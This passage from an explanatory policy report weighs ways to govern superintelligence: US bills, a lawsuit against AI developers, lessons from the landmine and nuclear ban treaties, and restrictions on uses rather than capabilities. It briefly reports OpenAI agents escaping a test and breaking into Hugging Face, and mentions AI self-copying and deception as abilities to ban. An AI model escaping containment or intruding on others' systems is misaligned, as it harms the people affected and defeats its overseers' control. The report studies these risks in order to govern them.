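| **Main control** | Disclosure and audits, with no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards, and limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to dealing with a race. It would let the government limit how fast a company's models improve and require meaningful human oversight of AI research, which could amount to a ban on fully automating that research. It would also make developers liable for unintended harm that their models do to outsiders. Emergency powers to halt a model would apply almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start, giving developers time to get ahead of the limits.

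A narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, might not have applied to the event that prompted it because of how it defines the systems and incidents it covers. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers systems offered to outside customers and incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test of a model that OpenAI had not released.

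The same bill would fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, or about $7.3 billion over a year. But the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes superintelligence as a $10 trillion goal, and a developer who believed that figure might pay the fine and carry on. A shutdown order would need stronger enforcement, such as the power to cut off a data centre or prosecute executives.

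Amodei published an outline for legislation on 30 November that would slow AI development without stopping it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that he wants mandatory testing and perhaps a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor. He also said Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Representative Greg Casar replied that blog posts were nice but laws were better. He and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and ban superintelligence permanently.

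Any of these laws could restrain American companies in their race with each other because it would bind all of them, but none would bind a Chinese laboratory. If the American lead is still about six months, one wait as long as Amodei suggests would leave them ahead, but two or three would use up the lead.

Passing a law will also be difficult. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their new Senate majority at 56 to 44. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Trump has called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", so supporters will need a good number of Republican votes.

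Some campaigners have gone to court instead of waiting for Congress. On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits, including Public Citizen and the Irreplaceable Education Fund, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They argue under California's unfair competition law that the companies are endangering public health and interfering with other people's computers. The complaint quotes the companies' own leaders on the danger, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. Miller had predicted that people would use existing laws against AI developers once opinion turned against them, and this suit is an attempt to do so.

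*AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs want an immediate order to stop each company from developing or deploying anything more capable than its own best current model. The day after they filed, no court had ruled and no defendant had responded. Even a complete victory would bind only the five developers, each to a different capability limit, and a company outside the suit could overtake them all.

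### Objections to a ban

Critics often object first to the definition of superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's summary defines it partly as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". A court would have to decide which humans and which tasks count, and today's systems already surpass most people at many tasks. The summary also covers systems capable of dominating humans, for example by overthrowing the US government. Nobody can safely test whether a system could do that, and a regulator who waited for proof would act too late.

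Supporters reply that a law can ban measurable steps that come before superintelligence, as nuclear agreements do with plutonium, but they disagree about which steps. Scher's group chose computing power because inspectors can measure it before a model exists. The lawyer expects companies to find ways round any computing limit and prefers to ban dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without permission or systematically deceiving people. Testers can find those abilities only after someone has trained the model, when the danger may already exist. A ban would probably need both kinds of limit, with computing limits as the first barrier and tests of ability as the second.

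Verification is a harder problem. Chips are easier to find than computer code, but new models also gain ability by using more computing when they answer a question, which a limit on training does not restrict. A new method that needed far fewer chips could make the whole system ineffective. Scher and colleagues admit both weaknesses and argue that they are a reason to act soon. In 2025 they thought their plan would work if governments adopted it immediately, and governments have not. Syria's undeclared bombs also show that a determined state can hide things from inspectors for years.

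A ban would also give up benefits, including medical discoveries that more capable systems might make. The treaty's drafters accept this because they think those benefits don't justify a 10 per cent chance of extinction, which many experts consider realistic. Their plan has one political advantage in that it takes away nothing people already use, so voters who rely on chatbots could support it and keep them. But patients whom a later system would have helped would still lose out, even if nobody could ever identify them.

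Some critics worry less about a ban itself than about its enforcement, because a government that tracks chips and questions researchers could abuse those powers. Scher's group answers that without a ban, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, which would concentrate power far more. This is a good answer for anyone who expects superintelligence soon and thinks somebody could control it. Anyone who doubts either has more reason to worry about government surveillance, which is the more certain danger.

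Mindplex makes the popular objection that if governments outlaw superintelligence, only outlaws will have it. It argues that research would move to China, to states such as North Korea or to criminal groups, and democracies would have no benevolent system to defend them. This is a strong argument against a ban in the West alone, and the two-developer example supports the same conclusion. It's weaker against a treaty that includes China and controls the supply of chips, since criminals would struggle to obtain thousands of them in secret.

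Whether China would join depends on what its leaders believe about the technology. Browne argues that no state has an interest in anyone building an uncontrollable system. If every government agreed, the race would end without much enforcement, because the lone builder's payoff in the example would fall from 5 to a large negative number. The race continues because some participants think they can win safely. Amodei, for instance, believes that safe AI is possible and that authoritarian states must not build it first. Inspectors can reassure him about what rivals are doing, but they can't settle whether superintelligence is controllable.

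Miller's followers would add that governments won't pass or enforce such a law until the public condemns what it forbids. Scher and colleagues partly concede this. They say the political will for their treaty doesn't exist, but expect it to appear once people and their leaders understand the danger.

Events in 2026 suggest that public concern moves legislators. The June forerunner of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden many state laws on AI development for three years. By December, after the Hugging Face breach, many warnings from AI researchers and an election in which AI was a major issue, none of the three main proposals would override stronger state laws. Associated Press cites a September poll in which 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports an earlier survey in which 65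 per cent, including 53 per cent of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

These answers express worry, which is different from stigma. People can want AI to slow down while using it every day and respecting a neighbour who works on it, just as drivers can support speed limits without condemning other drivers. Law may therefore need less moral condemnation than Miller supposes, at least when it regulates companies rather than users. A treaty requiring governments to give up a military advantage would probably need more condemnation. In early December the advocacy group Irreplaceable, whose education fund is among the plaintiffs in San Francisco, began a seven-figure campaign, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, to halt frontier development.

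## The case for ban treaties as a way to create stigma

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted needs the United States and China to lead it, and so far neither government has taken it up. Supporters of ban treaties think other states can act without those two. Willing governments would outlaw a weapon or technology straight away, knowing that the states that own it will stay out. The treaty can't force the owners to do anything, but supporters hope it will disgrace them, so that their own voters, allies and banks make the weapon more trouble than it is worth. Miller expects public disgust to come first and law to follow, whereas these supporters hope the law will create the disgust.

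### How a treaty might restrain states that reject it

The best-known statement of the argument comes from Beatrice Fihn, who ran the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition of campaign groups, when it won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2017. Sauer and Reveraert quote her view that stigma can make a weapon incompatible with "the identity a state wishes to hold in the world". A government that thinks of itself as law-abiding can ignore a protest march more easily than a treaty, because many other states have accepted a legal duty to do without the weapon and the government has to explain why it can't do the same. Fihn expects those explanations to become harder to give. Considine (2019), in *Contests of legitimacy and value*, adds that Fihn sees little hope of disarmament while governments value the bomb as a strategic asset, so the treaty has to change that view before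 it can reduce the number of warheads.

The political scientist Adam Bower explains how the pressure might reach a state that never signed. Such a state still has alliances, trade agreements and a reputation to protect, and many of its partners may have accepted the ban. For instance, a country outside the landmine treaty may fight beside allies whose soldiers can't lawfully help it lay mines. Bower tested the idea on landmines in *Norms Without the Great Powers* and found that the treaty had changed the behaviour of major military powers outside it, including the United States.

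### How campaigners changed the reputation of landmines

An anti-personnel mine explodes when somebody steps on or handles it, whether that person is a soldier or a child. Armies had laid mines since the nineteenth century, and until the 1990s most officers regarded them as ordinary equipment.

Surgeons produced the first evidence against antipersonnel mines. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which runs hospitals for people wounded in war, began to see growing numbers of mine victims in the late 1980s. Coupland and Korver (1991), in *Injuries from antipersonnel mines*, studied 757 of these patients at two hospitals and found three patterns of injury. People who stood on a buried mine usually lost a foot or leg and needed the most blood and surgery. People near a mine when it went off had scattered fragment wounds. People who had picked one up had severe injuries to the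 arms and face. The ICRC called the problem a worldwide epidemic and estimated that mines were killing or wounding about 24,000 people a year.

This evidence mattered because armies did not control it. *From Landmines to Algorithms* (Kamnerdrat, 2026) explains that, until then, governments held most of the information about mines and could answer complaints by citing military necessity. Groups such as Physicians for Human Rights used field data from Cambodia to present mines as a public health crisis, a subject on which doctors had more authority than generals.

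Campaigners also disputed that mines were militarily necessary. The ICRC found no published historical study of whether mines were worth having, so it commissioned one from a British brigadier, Patrick Blagden. Blagden reviewed conflicts over 55 years and found none in which anti-personnel mines had played a major part in the outcome. A defence minister who accepted this could give up mines without feeling that he had weakened the army.

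A third technique was to associate mines with weapons that people already abhorred. Campaigners compared mines to poison gas and called them weapons of mass destruction in slow motion. Richard Price, who also studied the chemical weapons taboo, calls this grafting, because it attaches a new norm to an established one.

Some of the campaign's claims were wrong or unproven. *Antipersonnel landmines* (Giannou, 1997) lists as fictions the claims that more than 100 million mines lay buried in over 70 countries and that most victims were civilians. Giannou was the medical coordinator of the ICRC's campaign for a ban. The stigma took hold anyway, and photographs of amputees and of Princess Diana walking through an Angolan minefield in January 1997 probably influenced the public more than any statistic did.

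### From a blocked forum to a treaty

Governments first discussed mines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. Any member could therefore block a ban, and a review conference in May 1996 agreed only on modest technical changes. The United States, France and Britain preferred to move the talks to the Conference on Disarmament, where a single objection could also stop them.

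In October 1996 Canada invited states that wanted a ban to negotiate one among themselves, outside both forums. They met in Vienna, Brussels and Oslo during 1997. Kamnerdrat describes how campaigners circulated legal drafts at the early meetings and criticised governments' proposals. They also pressed reluctant governments at home. In France, the charity Handicap International roused so much anger about civilian injuries that the government gave up on the Conference on Disarmament and joined the Canadian process. Britain also broke with the American position.

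In December 1997, 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty in Ottawa. It forbids its members to use, stockpile, produce or transfer anti-personnel mines, and obliges them to destroy their stocks, clear mined land and help victims. It has no permanent inspectorate like the OPCW, so it is a fairly good test of what a treaty can do mainly through reputation.

The Mine Ban Treaty has had large effects. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, according to the ICRC. More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that in late 2026 only five states outside the treaty appeared to be actively producing or developing them, including Poland, which had just left. Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, a five-year high but far below the ICRC's old estimate of 24,000 a year. The two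 figures are only roughly comparable, because the later one counts recorded cases and casualties also depend on which wars are under way.

The effect on states outside the treaty is harder to establish. The United States never joined, yet its forces last used anti-personnel mines on a significant scale in the 1991 Gulf War, and in 2014 President Obama ruled out using them anywhere except the Korean Peninsula. Bower's theory explains this restraint well, but Congress had stopped exports of the mines in 1992, five years before the treaty, so the campaign must have had some effect before the treaty did. Bower also cautions, according to *Norms Without the Great Powers*, a review of his book in E-International Relations, that some states outside the treaty have tried to avoid its standard through alternative legal arrangements. Russia and Myanmar have continued to lay mines. The treaty seems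 to have put the most pressure on non-members with a free press and allies in the treaty.

### Cluster munitions and the makers of weapons

Campaigners repeated the method with cluster munitions, which are bombs, rockets or shells that scatter many small bomblets. Some bomblets fail to explode and later injure people, much as landmines do. Talks in the CCW again made little progress, so Norway began separate talks with willing states, and more than 100 governments adopted a ban in Dublin in May 2008. The United States, Russia and China did not join.

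This time campaigners focused on the producers' investors, publishing a "Hall of Shame" of banks and funds. Sauer and Reveraert cite a 2016 report that the list had led some countries to suspend their involvement with these firms. ST Engineering of Singapore said in 2015 that it no longer made cluster munitions, although Singapore had not signed the treaty. In August 2016 Textron, the last American producer of cluster bombs, announced that it would stop too. It blamed falling orders and the difficulty of getting political approval for foreign sales. A few months earlier, the Obama administration had held up a delivery to Saudi Arabia after reports of civilian casualties in Yemen.

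Neither company had a legal duty to stop, so these cases are some of the best evidence that a treaty can work through reputation alone. But both companies were also easy targets. Textron makes business jets and helicopters, and cluster bombs brought in a small part of its revenue. A firm whose whole business is the stigmatised product would find it much harder to stop making it.

### The withdrawals

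Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 reversed much of this progress in eastern Europe. The main events came in this order:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | The United States begins sending cluster munitions to Ukraine |
| July 2024 | Lithuania's parliament votes to leave the cluster munitions treaty |
| November 2024 | The United States starts supplying anti-personnel mines to Ukraine |
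| March 2025 | Lithuania becomes the first state to leave the cluster munitions treaty |
| June–August 2025 | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland give notice that they will leave the Mine Ban Treaty |
| July 2025 | Ukraine announces that it is suspending the Mine Ban Treaty until the war ends |
| December 2025–February 2026 | The five withdrawals take effect |

These were the first withdrawals in the mine treaty's history. The five governments blamed the "security situation in our region" (quoted in Los Angeles Times, *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high*, 2026). According to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026), Poland now intends to acquire almost 15 million mines from domestic manufacturers, and Polish officials have raised the possibility of exporting some to allies. Finland plans to start producing a million in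 2028, the same article reports. Lithuania has begun talks with Poland and Ukraine about production.

Ukraine's legal position is worse. The treaty does not let members suspend it, and a state that gives notice of withdrawal during a war remains a member until the war ends. Ukraine is therefore still bound, but it has been making and using mines, some of them 3D-printed and dropped from drones. The Trump administration reversed earlier US limits on landmines in 2025. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) reports visual evidence that American aircraft may have scattered anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty doesn't cover, in or near populated parts of Iran in March 2026.

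The order of events suggests that the stigma weakened before the law did. The United States had openly supplied Ukraine with both kinds of weapon, with little political backlash, before any of the five gave notice on mines. Ministers then argued in public that their armies needed mines, and parliaments agreed. Poland has even announced how many mines it wants, whereas governments that hire mercenaries go to some trouble to hide it. The law restrained the five governments slightly longer, because they formally withdrew before they began rearming, which delayed them by about six months.

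Ukraine's legal ban on mines failed in practice well before the government announced any suspension of it. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025) found growing signs that Ukrainian forces had laid new mines over the previous year, and Ukraine had asked the United States for more in 2024. But the stigma can't have been strong by then either, since a government that feared disgrace would hardly have made the request.

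Both failures probably happened because governments changed their minds about how useful mines are. Blagden had told governments that they would lose little by giving up mines, and the war in Ukraine persuaded Russia's neighbours otherwise. They may be mistaken. Adam Ploszka of Amnesty International complained that nobody had produced data showing that mines stopped Russian troops. Portal Obronny's *Miny przeciwpiechotne zabijają coraz więcej osób. Polska wycofała się z kluczowego traktatu* (2026), which reports his remarks, adds that military experts credit many layers of obstacles with stopping them. The norm against mines may also have been weak in some of these countries, since Finland and Poland had joined the treaty only in 2012.

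The treaty has not collapsed. It had 162 members in November 2026, including Lebanon, which had joined during a conflict. At least 22 members expressed deep concern at the withdrawals, and at least 80,000 Europeans signed a petition against them. The stigma still seems to hold where governments feel safe, and in a few places where they do not feel safe.

### The nuclear ban treaty

ICAN modelled its campaign on the one against landmines, but nuclear weapons posed a different problem because people already found them horrifying and still accepted that certain governments should own them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gave five of those governments a legal basis for doing so. Considine argues that making the weapons seem more horrifying may therefore not affect the legitimacy of owning them.

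The campaign began by shifting discussion from deterrence to burns, radiation and the impossibility of helping survivors. Three conferences on these effects followed in Oslo, Nayarit and Vienna in 2013 and 2014. After the last, Austria issued a pledge to "stigmatise, prohibit and eliminate nuclear weapons", which 127 countries endorsed. A UN working group then considered what kind of treaty to negotiate. One option was a full convention with deadlines and verification. A group of 21 states, including several American allies, wanted gradual steps within existing agreements. Campaigners had come to favour a short ban treaty that non-nuclear states could conclude on their own.

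On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and only the Netherlands voted against. The treaty bans the weapons at every stage, from development to use. It also forbids members to host other states' nuclear weapons or to help anyone do what it prohibits. Some banks have taken the ban on assistance to cover investment, though the text doesn't mention finance.

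The clearest effects are on investors. The Dutch peace organisation PAX keeps a list of financial institutions that shun the makers of nuclear weapons entirely, and Sauer and Reveraert report that it grew from 8 to 18 between 2014 and 2016. The number of institutions on its "Hall of Shame" fell from 411 to 390. These changes came before the treaty, so they can be evidence only of the wider campaign's effect. In January 2018 the largest Dutch pension fund, ABP, decided to sell its holdings in the industry. The Belgian bank KBC followed in June and named the treaty as a reason.

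KBC's decision is direct evidence that the treaty influenced a company in a country that hadn't signed it. It is doubtful whether such decisions slow warhead production. When one fund sells its shares, another can buy them, and the manufacturers' customers are governments that have already decided to pay. Textron depended on foreign buyers who needed political approval, but a firm building missiles for its own government doesn't.

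Evidence about public opinion is more mixed. In the Netherlands, PAX collected 40,000 signatures, enough to force a parliamentary debate in April 2016. The Netherlands then became the only NATO member to attend the treaty negotiations, but voted against the treaty. Polls that ICAN commissioned in 2018 found large majorities in favour of joining in Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, all of which host American nuclear bombs. None of the four has joined. People may favour a treaty but not care enough about it to change their vote.

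No nuclear-armed state has moved towards disarmament because of the treaty. On the day it was adopted, the United States, Britain and France said they did not intend ever to join. In 2018 Sauer and Reveraert thought Britain was the most likely to come under pressure, partly because the Labour leader, Jeremy Corbyn, had campaigned against nuclear weapons all his life. Labour lost the 2019 election, and in 2021 Britain raised the limit on its nuclear stockpile. UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026) reports that more than 12,000 warheads remained at the end of 2026 and that the president of the UN General Assembly expected the number to grow. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals had expired in February 2026.

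ICAN claims a smaller kind of influence. Its executive director, Melissa Parke, pointed out that around the time of the treaty's first review conference, Britain opened an inquiry into the treatment of its nuclear test veterans and France widened compensation for test victims (Los Angeles Times, *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations*, 2026). The timing alone doesn't show that the conference caused either step, and a government can compensate the victims of old tests while modernising its weapons.

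Critics say the treaty makes matters worse by dividing governments into two camps. Governments may defend their weapons more stubbornly when criticised. The pressure is also uneven. Sauer and Reveraert expect a livelier debate in democracies, where campaigners can organise and voters can punish ministers. If they are right, a ban treaty puts more pressure on Britain and France than on Russia, China or North Korea. Brad Roberts, a former American defence official, warned that US allies who joined would significantly damage the protection they get from US nuclear weapons. Supporters can answer that disarmament had already stalled before 2017, so the treaty did not cause the stalemate.

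Considine argues, more basically, that the treaty's supporters didn't challenge enough. During the negotiations they debated whether members should be able to withdraw and how the new treaty should relate to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The negotiators kept a withdrawal clause, which implies that a bad enough threat could justify having the bomb. They also took care to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty intact, including the special status it gives five nuclear powers. The mine treaty's history supports the worry about withdrawal, since Russia's neighbours used such a clause to leave.

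### Could middle powers outlaw superintelligence?

Under one detailed plan, middle powers, meaning states too weak to win an AI race or stop one alone, would outlaw superintelligence without waiting for the superpowers. Members would accept inspections like those Scher and colleagues propose. They would also restrict exports of AI chips and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. If a state crossed agreed limits on AI research, all members would jointly impose sanctions, then embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they could claim a right of self-defence. The agreement would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20 per cent of both the world's population and its economic output. The European Union and India together would roughly meet both conditions.

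The plan relies far more on penalties than on shame, so it is closer to the case for enforceable law than Fihn's treaty is. It still depends on her central assumption that a majority without a dangerous technology can change the behaviour of a minority that has it or is building it. Krause (2014), in *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics*, found that such campaigns need uncertainty about policy, a chance to reframe the issue, substantial resources and strategic partners. Campaigners against superintelligence have some of these. Few governments have a settled policy on it, and the Statement on Superintelligence drew support from both left and right.

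The ICRC could point to thousands of amputees when it campaigned against landmines, but campaigners for a ban on superintelligence have no victims to point to because nobody has built it. Kamnerdrat sees the same weakness in the campaign against autonomous weapons, which opponents can dismiss as futuristic. The Hugging Face breach gave the public a real event to worry about, but it caused no casualties.

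The argument about usefulness also works against stigmatising superintelligence. Blagden could tell generals that mines had never decided a war, but the companies and governments pursuing superintelligence do so because they think it would be decisive. The nearest equivalent to Blagden's study would be convincing evidence that nobody could control such a system, and experts disagree on whether anyone could.

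Middle powers have leverage that the landmine campaign lacked. Any country with a modest arms industry can make a mine, but the most advanced AI chips depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. A coalition that included the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea could do the superpowers real damage. But these places rely on American protection, so they would risk much more by defying Washington than France and Britain did when they split from it over mines. The plan's drafters admit that a superpower which believed victory was close might accept even complete isolation.

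What members give up also matters. The mine treaty drew in countries that made and stockpiled mines, and they destroyed their stockpiles, so the ban's supporters had clearly given something up. No member of the nuclear ban treaty had nuclear weapons when it joined. A superintelligence treaty among middle powers would be more like the nuclear one, with a few exceptions. The most important is Britain, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

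Partial success would also help much less than it did with mines. Every country that gave up mines made some fields safer, regardless of what Russia and Myanmar did. But a ban on superintelligence would fail if even one developer outside it built a system as dangerous as the ban's supporters fear.

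## The case for restricting particular uses of AI instead of capabilities

Supporters of a fourth view would let developers build general-purpose AI systems and restrict what people do with them, whereas a ban on superintelligence is meant to stop anyone from building a certain kind of system. They argue that a chatbot used for homework, tax returns and chemistry has no single purpose for campaigners to condemn or legislators to forbid, but that both groups can target its use to defraud pensioners, which nearly everyone already thinks is wrong.

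Much of the argument is an attack on the comparison with nuclear weapons, which many proposals for controlling AI rely on.

### Where the nuclear analogy breaks down

Nobody can make a nuclear bomb without plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Afina and Lewis (2023) point out in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that these materials are scarce and leave traces that inspectors can detect in tiny amounts on a routine visit. AI, by contrast, is software that developers increasingly design for mass use.

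Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium, and the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted depends on controlling them. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that this is unlikely to work for long. It cites reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China and predicts that Chinese firms will learn to make their own.

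Nuclear suppliers can also separate civilian uses of nuclear technology from weapons. A country can run a power station on imported fuel without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, and the United States has agreements on roughly these terms with nearly 50 countries. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, find no such dividing line in AI, because a system that helps a scientist design a drug could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

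The third difference is that AI models are easy to copy. Intelligence agencies have a fair chance of noticing when reactors or centrifuges cross a border. But anyone can download a model once its developer publishes it, and a little extra training is often enough to remove its safeguards.

Klyman and Piliero would therefore concentrate on conduct, as several older agreements do. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi pledged not to steal intellectual property by hacking, although both countries remained able to do so. The Incidents at Sea Agreement restrained dangerous manoeuvres by American and Soviet forces without limiting the forces themselves. The Outer Space Treaty lets states develop powerful space technology but forbids them to station nuclear weapons in space. Such agreements should last longer than limits on hardware because they don't become outdated when the hardware changes. But they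 depend on detecting misconduct, and dangerous manoeuvres by a warship are much easier to detect than hacking.

McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, defends part of the analogy between nuclear weapons and AI. The Non-Proliferation Treaty helped make it disgraceful for a government to seek nuclear weapons, and a similar treaty could do the same for the most reckless uses and forms of AI. The argument doesn't require AI to resemble uranium, but McNamara accepts that easy copying would make the stigma much harder to maintain, and that governments would struggle to agree on which of AI's many dangers to condemn. McNamara suggests starting with a few military practices, such as targeted killing and the use of autonomous weapons, with chip tracking and licences as a second line of defence.

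The two sides disagree less than they appear to, since McNamara wants to stigmatise practices and Klyman and Piliero want norms of conduct. The nuclear taboo that Tannenwald describes also restricts use. The nuclear record is therefore a reasonable precedent for making one use of a technology unthinkable, but a poor one for denying people access to a general-purpose technology.

### When waiting for misuse is too late

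The opposing argument, that some capabilities need restricting before anyone misuses them, goes back to *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023). The paper describes misuse as a chain in which somebody obtains a capability and uses it, the harm spreads, and other people respond. Societies mostly intervene late in the chain, by catching and punishing offenders. The paper concedes that intervening late is usually better, because restrictions on capabilities would also stop legitimate uses, such as a security specialist asking how to hack a network in order to protect it.

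They call the problem the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, and propose weighing four things:

1. how many misuses there are for each legitimate use;
2. how much harm an average misuse does, compared with the good an average use does;
3. how much likelier the restriction is to catch a misuse than to catch a legitimate use by mistake;
4. how much it reduces the harm of the misuses it catches, compared with the value of the uses it catches.

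Multiplying the four ratios gives the harm prevented for each unit of benefit lost, so a result above 1 favours the restriction.

Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot gets 10,000 useful requests for every harmful one, and that a filter blocks 90 per cent of harmful requests and 1 per cent of useful ones. The filter then blocks 100 useful requests for every harmful request people send. If a useful answer does 1 unit of good and a harmful answer does 10 units of harm, the filter prevents 9 units of harm but loses 100 units of good, a ratio of 0.09. If a harmful answer does 1,000 units of harm, the filter prevents 900 units for the same loss, a ratio of 9. A filter this imprecise is therefore well worth having against requests about nerve agents, but not against requests for rude jokes.

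Anderljung and Hazell therefore favour restricting capabilities when the possible harm is very large, later defences are weak and the restriction can be fairly precise. Their best example is MegaSyn, a program that searches for new drugs and normally marks down molecules likely to be toxic. In 2021 two researchers reversed that setting and ran the program on a 2015 MacBook. Within hours it had listed more than 40,000 toxins, and it predicted that some would be deadlier than the nerve agent VX.

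Nobody can protect every railway station from poison gas, and punishing attackers afterwards doesn't save their victims. Anderljung and Hazell would offer programs that can design toxic molecules only through an online service that withholds the most toxic results, keeps a log and lets researchers with a good reason apply for an exception. They think controls on chemical ingredients and on firms that make molecules to order probably matter even more. The makers of MegaSyn, one such program, used public data and software, so a capable group could build its own version, and the restrictions would reduce the number of potential poisoners without eliminating them.

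Stopping a model from writing fraudulent emails tailored to their victims is harder to justify. These emails read much like marketing, so a model that refused to write them would also refuse a lot of honest work, and email filters can catch some of them later. Banning a program built only to undress people in photographs is much easier to justify, since the ban takes away almost nothing of value.

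Supporters of use restrictions are right that a general-purpose model has no dangerous component that an inspector could remove. But a developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and can filter its output, while leaving it useful for other tasks. A chatbot that won't explain how to make VX can still help with a tax return. These safeguards are imperfect, and someone with the right skills can remove them from a published model. How much that matters depends on whether a society could withstand the first few misuses.

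### Proposed red lines and existing law

A red line is a limit on AI behaviour or use that its proposers say must never be crossed. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea partly to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which treat some risks as intolerable no matter how carefully people manage them.

The best-known proposal is the Global Call for AI Red Lines of September 2025. Three research and advocacy organisations led it: The Future Society, the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence. It asked governments to reach a political agreement on verifiable prohibitions by the end of 2026. The campaign reports agreement at its workshops on six areas:

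- mass manipulation;
- children's safety;
- loss of control over AI systems;
- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons;
- offensive cyber capabilities;
- lethal autonomous weapons.

The Call covers some uses, but most of its categories are capabilities. It proposes that testers independent of the developer check a model before release, and that an international body audit compliance.

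*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines whether national law could supply the material for such an agreement. It covers the European Union and 19 other jurisdictions, including Britain, India, Brazil, Japan and Kenya, none of which hosts a developer of the most advanced models. In June and July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' guidance, and classified each relevant provision from its original text. They recorded that a jurisdiction had no rule on a subject only after completing a predefined search, and outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction. They included binding law, drafts and voluntary guidance, but excluded military and national-security rules.

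Of the 127 prohibitions found, 90 target a use of AI, 24 target a capability and 13 target a harmful outcome. About half of the prohibitions on use are in binding law, compared with a fifth of those on capabilities. More than half of the 127 don't specify who would notice a breach, and none sets a capability level at which it takes effect.

Only 43 per cent of these prohibitions fall within the Global Call's six areas for red lines. The share rises to 54 per cent under a list from the Seventh Athens Roundtable, a 2025 meeting on AI governance, mainly because that list adds human rights and justice. The addition covers eight EU bans on practices such as scraping faces from the internet, which fall outside the Global Call's six areas.

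Schwab and colleagues found the fewest prohibitions for the worst dangers. Only one across the 20 jurisdictions concerns CBRN weapons, and none concerns offensive cyber capability. They counted general laws only if the text specifically extended to AI, so they left out ordinary bans on chemical weapons. Someone who made a nerve agent with a chatbot's help would still be committing a crime in most of these places, but the law there restricts the chatbot's developer much less. Unpublished security rules may fill some of the gap, and the mapping doesn't cover the United States or China, where most of the leading developers are.

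The ratio of 90 to 24 suggests that governments find uses easier to ban than capabilities, as supporters of the fourth view would expect. Legislators could often add the new bans to existing criminal law or online-safety rules. Schwab and colleagues are less happy about this, because a regulator can test a capability before release but can enforce a ban on use only after somebody has broken it. That delay is tolerable for scraping photographs but much less so for releasing a virus.

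### The European Union's banned practices

The EU has the largest body of binding prohibitions in the mapping. Harneys' *The EU AI Act* (2025) lists the practices that Article 5 of the Act has banned since 2 February 2025:

- manipulating people subliminally or deceptively in ways that cause significant harm;
- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty to similar effect;
- scoring people on their social behaviour or personality;
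- building face-recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping;
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- using biometric data to infer traits such as race, political views or sexual orientation;
- identifying people in public places in real time for law enforcement, with limited exceptions.

Most of these bans depend on setting and purpose. An employer can't use emotion-reading software to see which staff are bored, but the same software may be lawful for a medical purpose. The Act leaves the capability in place, as supporters of use restrictions want, but this means an inspector has to find out what the employer is doing with the software.

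Companies that break the rules risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act in August 2026. The AI Office handles systems from companies that also made the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into the largest online platforms. National authorities handle most of the rest, as The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026) explains. No fine for a banned practice had been widely reported by early December. Some companies may have quietly dropped products because of the bans, but nobody seems to have measured this.

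### Sexualised deepfakes and the Grok scandal

In 2026 the EU added sexualised deepfakes to the list after a scandal. A deepfake is a realistic image, video or recording made or altered with AI. Apps that "undress" people in photographs were already popular, and Euronews (2026) reports more than 705 million downloads of deepfake pornography apps worldwide.

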